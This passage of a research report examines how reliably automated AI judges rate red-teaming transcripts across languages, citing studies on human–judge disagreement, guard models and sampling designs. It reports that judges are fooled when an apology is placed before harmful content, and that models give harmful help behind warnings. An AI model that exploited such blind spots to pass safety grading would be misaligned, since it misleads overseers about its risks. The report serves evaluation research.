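The judge also can't correct for differences that arose before it received the transcripts. If A's attackers are more skilled, or B's translator turned "forge" into "copy", the two rates will still differ.

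### Warnings followed by help

The joint exercise by government institutes tried such a judge in ten languages. The organisers chose a language model other than the two under test, based on its cost and its performance in small trials. Vij and colleagues then compared its labels with those of the human annotators. The labels differed in more than 5% of cases in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

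The most common cause was that the judge often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the human annotator thought so much detail encouraged the user to go ahead with the test.

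The Cantonese annotator's doubts about the guide suggest that some of these mismatches reflect an unclear policy more than a bad judge. The Telugu figure is also based on comparing the judge with only one person, whose mistakes count against the judge.

The percentages may also include disagreements that don't affect a success rate. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed in 97% of cases on whether a response was acceptable, so that question alone doesn't explain the 8.3% discrepancy. They disagreed more often about whether a response counted as a refusal, so the published figures probably cover both questions.

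The Japanese institute published enough detail to separate the two. The table covers 400 responses from each model to prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the annotators | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Share of the annotators' failures that the judge caught | 51% | 37% |
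| Agreement on acceptability | 90.0% | 95.3% |

The judge agreed with the annotators on at least 90% of the responses but caught only 51% of Model 1's failures and 37% of Model 2's. It ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the ratio between their failure rates, from 2.7 to 3.7. The difference between 51% and 37% could be due to chance. Still, a client who corrected Model 2's failure rate with the judge's error rate on Model 1 would get 5.4% instead of 7.5%.

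The judge never flagged a response that the annotators accepted, but the Japanese annotators could see its verdicts and may have hesitated to overrule it when it rated a response unacceptable. In South Korea, reviewers sometimes reconsidered their verdicts after reading the judge's. This may have corrected some mistakes, but it also makes the judge look more accurate than it would in a comparison with independent raters.

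The judge made different kinds of errors in different languages. In Kiswahili, it sometimes rejected responses that people accepted. In Farsi, it accepted responses that were mostly safe but included an unsafe detail, such as advice to talk directly to a neighbour who was making illegal guns. The English version of that response advised the user to avoid contact and call the authorities. In many of the cases where the Farsi response was less safe than the English one, the problem was a detail like this, so relying on the judge would have hidden part of a real difference between the languages.

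### Judges that respond to an apology

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether superficial wording sways automated judges. They collected 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts on topics such as misinformation and self-harm. Three trained annotators decided which response in each pair was better in safety and quality, and 11 language models did the same. The models, all from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, matched the human majority 62% to 71% of the time.

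No judge reached 60% on self-harm, while the best one reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. If one vendor's attackers prefer self-harm and another's prefer child sexual abuse material, a common judge will be less accurate for the first vendor. The annotators had a detailed rubric and examples that the judges did not receive, so better instructions might narrow the gap.

The researchers then paired each response with a copy of itself that began with an apology and a refusal. The harmful content that followed was unchanged, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless preferred the apologetic copy in almost every pair. Command R, a model from the AI company Cohere, more often preferred the original, and its larger version, Command R Plus, almost always recognised a tie. (Both researchers work at Cohere.)

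The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points. That is still enough to make a model that apologizes seem safer than one that gives the same help without apologizing.

A judge's sensitivity to apologies could also distort comparisons between languages. In the joint exercise, the models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem impolite. The judge often missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start of the response. A judge that associates safety with an opening such as "I'm sorry, I can't" may therefore misread responses in languages where people refuse differently.

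Judges can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated comparisons with the models' randomness set to zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no judge's overall results moved by more than one percentage point. This inconsistency has little effect on a success rate, but it matters more to a developer deciding whether a particular response needs fixing.

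### Close to chance on successful attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports worse results. The researchers attacked four downloadable models with 100 harmful requests, using five automated methods. People graded 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges built for safety work, including Llama Guard 3.

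Many judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing on a version of the data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests, but on 58% of the responses from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the method of attack, so two vendors with different kinds of attackers could get different error rates from the same judge, even in the same language.

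Moving a judge's threshold can correct it if it is merely too strict or too lenient, but no threshold can separate harmful from harmless responses when their scores overlap as much as they did for these judges. The audit measured how often JailJudge, one of the four, would give a higher harm score to a random harmful response than to a random harmless one. On Llama's responses, the figure ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

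These results look worse than they would in ordinary use because of how the researchers chose the responses. To save money, they sent people only the responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Suppose an ordinary validation set has 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge always classifies correctly, and the judge is right on 57% of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is then about 96%, even though it might barely beat chance in this audit.

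However, most successful attacks are among the responses that aren't plain refusals, so the 96% gives a client little reassurance. The human labels also suggest that most of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. The audit reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps their percentages. Going by the counts, people confirmed only about 22% of the flags. One attack tried each request up to 10,000 times, so false alarms had unusually many chances to build up.

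The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and their errors are independent, a goal with one flag has a 22% chance of being a real success, and a goal with five flags has a 71% chance. Flags on the same goal probably share errors, so 71% is too high.

Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. One of the four judges was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong about a response. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with a panel of three models whose biases partly offset each other, but that panel was still sensitive to apologies.

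The audit also proposes a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Part of this gain may be luck, because the researchers picked the requests using the same data they used to measure it. A success rate based only on harms that software easily recognises would also leave out subtler ones.

It is uncertain how far the audit applies to human red teaming today. Software wrote the attacks, and some of its methods add strings of meaningless characters that people rarely use. The four judges are also much weaker than current frontier models. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model seemed willing to help, even if its instructions would never work. A judge designed for a different policy would therefore appear inaccurate.

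### Harmful responses are harder to judge than harmful requests

Newer models do better in *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This set of 51,000 safety examples covers 13 language settings and is based on regional AI regulations. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each example after reading the rule it was meant to test. The researchers kept an example only if at least four of the five agreed.

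To check these labels, the researchers recruited people whose first or primary language matched that of the examples. Ten people judged each sampled item, and their individual verdicts matched the machine-made labels 81.6% of the time on average. Agreement was 88.1% for the simplest user requests but only 72.6% for responses, which are what raters in red teaming judge. The lower figure is low given that the researchers had already discarded examples on which the five models disagreed, though the responses were also harder to judge because they had been deliberately made borderline.

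When annotators match the labels 72.6% of the time, the 27.4% mismatch can come from the annotators' mistakes as well as from errors in the labels. Annotators may disagree with each other even more often than with the labels. If each annotator departed from the labels independently, two annotators would agree with each other on only about 60% of the responses. To find out whether the labels or the annotators are less reliable, a client needs to know how often annotators agree with each other.

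Zhao and colleagues also used their labels to test guard models, smaller models that screen conversations for harm and could serve as cheap judges. One of the strongest, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, caught 94% of the simplest unsafe requests but only 44% of the unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 44% of those requests and 3% of the responses. A client who tested a judge only on harmful requests could therefore badly overestimate how many harmful responses it would catch.

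### When the judge is as good as people

The best recent evidence for automated rating comes from outside AI safety. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. They labelled the texts themselves and gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less.

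The same texts tended to divide all three groups. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and the more capable models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements between a person and a model come from ambiguous texts or rules, and that the human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct.

This is a fair challenge to the studies above, most of which treat human labels as correct. If a client's alternative is a poorly supervised crowd, a good language model may well be the better rater. But the human standard in this comparison was not especially high, because the three researchers deliberately never discussed difficult cases, whereas a vendor's raters would usually have calibration sessions. The political texts also weren't written to mislead a reader, while a successful attack often produces a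 response that looks harmless.

Simply comparing agreement figures can also make an automated judge look better than it is. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, measured agreement on whether a model had started to answer a harmful request or shown willingness to. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.415 among the human raters and 0.378 after the researchers added an automated one. They concluded from the small drop that the automated rater was a reasonable substitute.

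The size of that drop depends on how many people rated each response. With three people, half of the pairs include the automated judge, and its average agreement with a person would be about 0.34. With ten, fewer than a fifth do, and the same drop would mean an agreement of only about 0.21. Reporting the judge's agreement with people separately from people's agreement with each other is more informative.

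### Dividing the work

The evidence supports having an automated judge rate every transcript while people check a random sample from each combination of language and tested model. The sample has to include responses the judge accepted, which the ICML audit left out.

Suppose an automated judge flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. People check 50 of the flagged transcripts and find that 40 are harmful. They also check 200 of the 900 it did not flag and find 6 harmful ones. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 10.7%, plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points. If the same people had rated 250 random transcripts without a judge, the margin would have been about 3.8 points. The judge makes the estimate more precise, but the client still needs 250 human ratings for each model in each language, or 5,000 for two models in ten languages.

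People can spend any remaining time on transcripts where several judges disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest. These cases are likely to reveal unclear rules. But they can't replace the random sample, because judges sometimes agree on the wrong answer.

The human raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and the judge, like a shared reference model, should be downloadable so that its version stays fixed. This also avoids a problem with commercial models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that their providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful queries for judgement.

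Checking the judge separately in each language brings back the differences between human pools that the judge was supposed to remove. Suppose a model fails in 10% of attempts in Korean, but the Korean raters recognise only 70% of those failures. Correcting the judge to match these raters would give a failure rate of about 7%, even if the judge had been right about every transcript. The client therefore has to measure human raters' errors too, using expert answers or bilingual raters, but only for the raters who check the samples.
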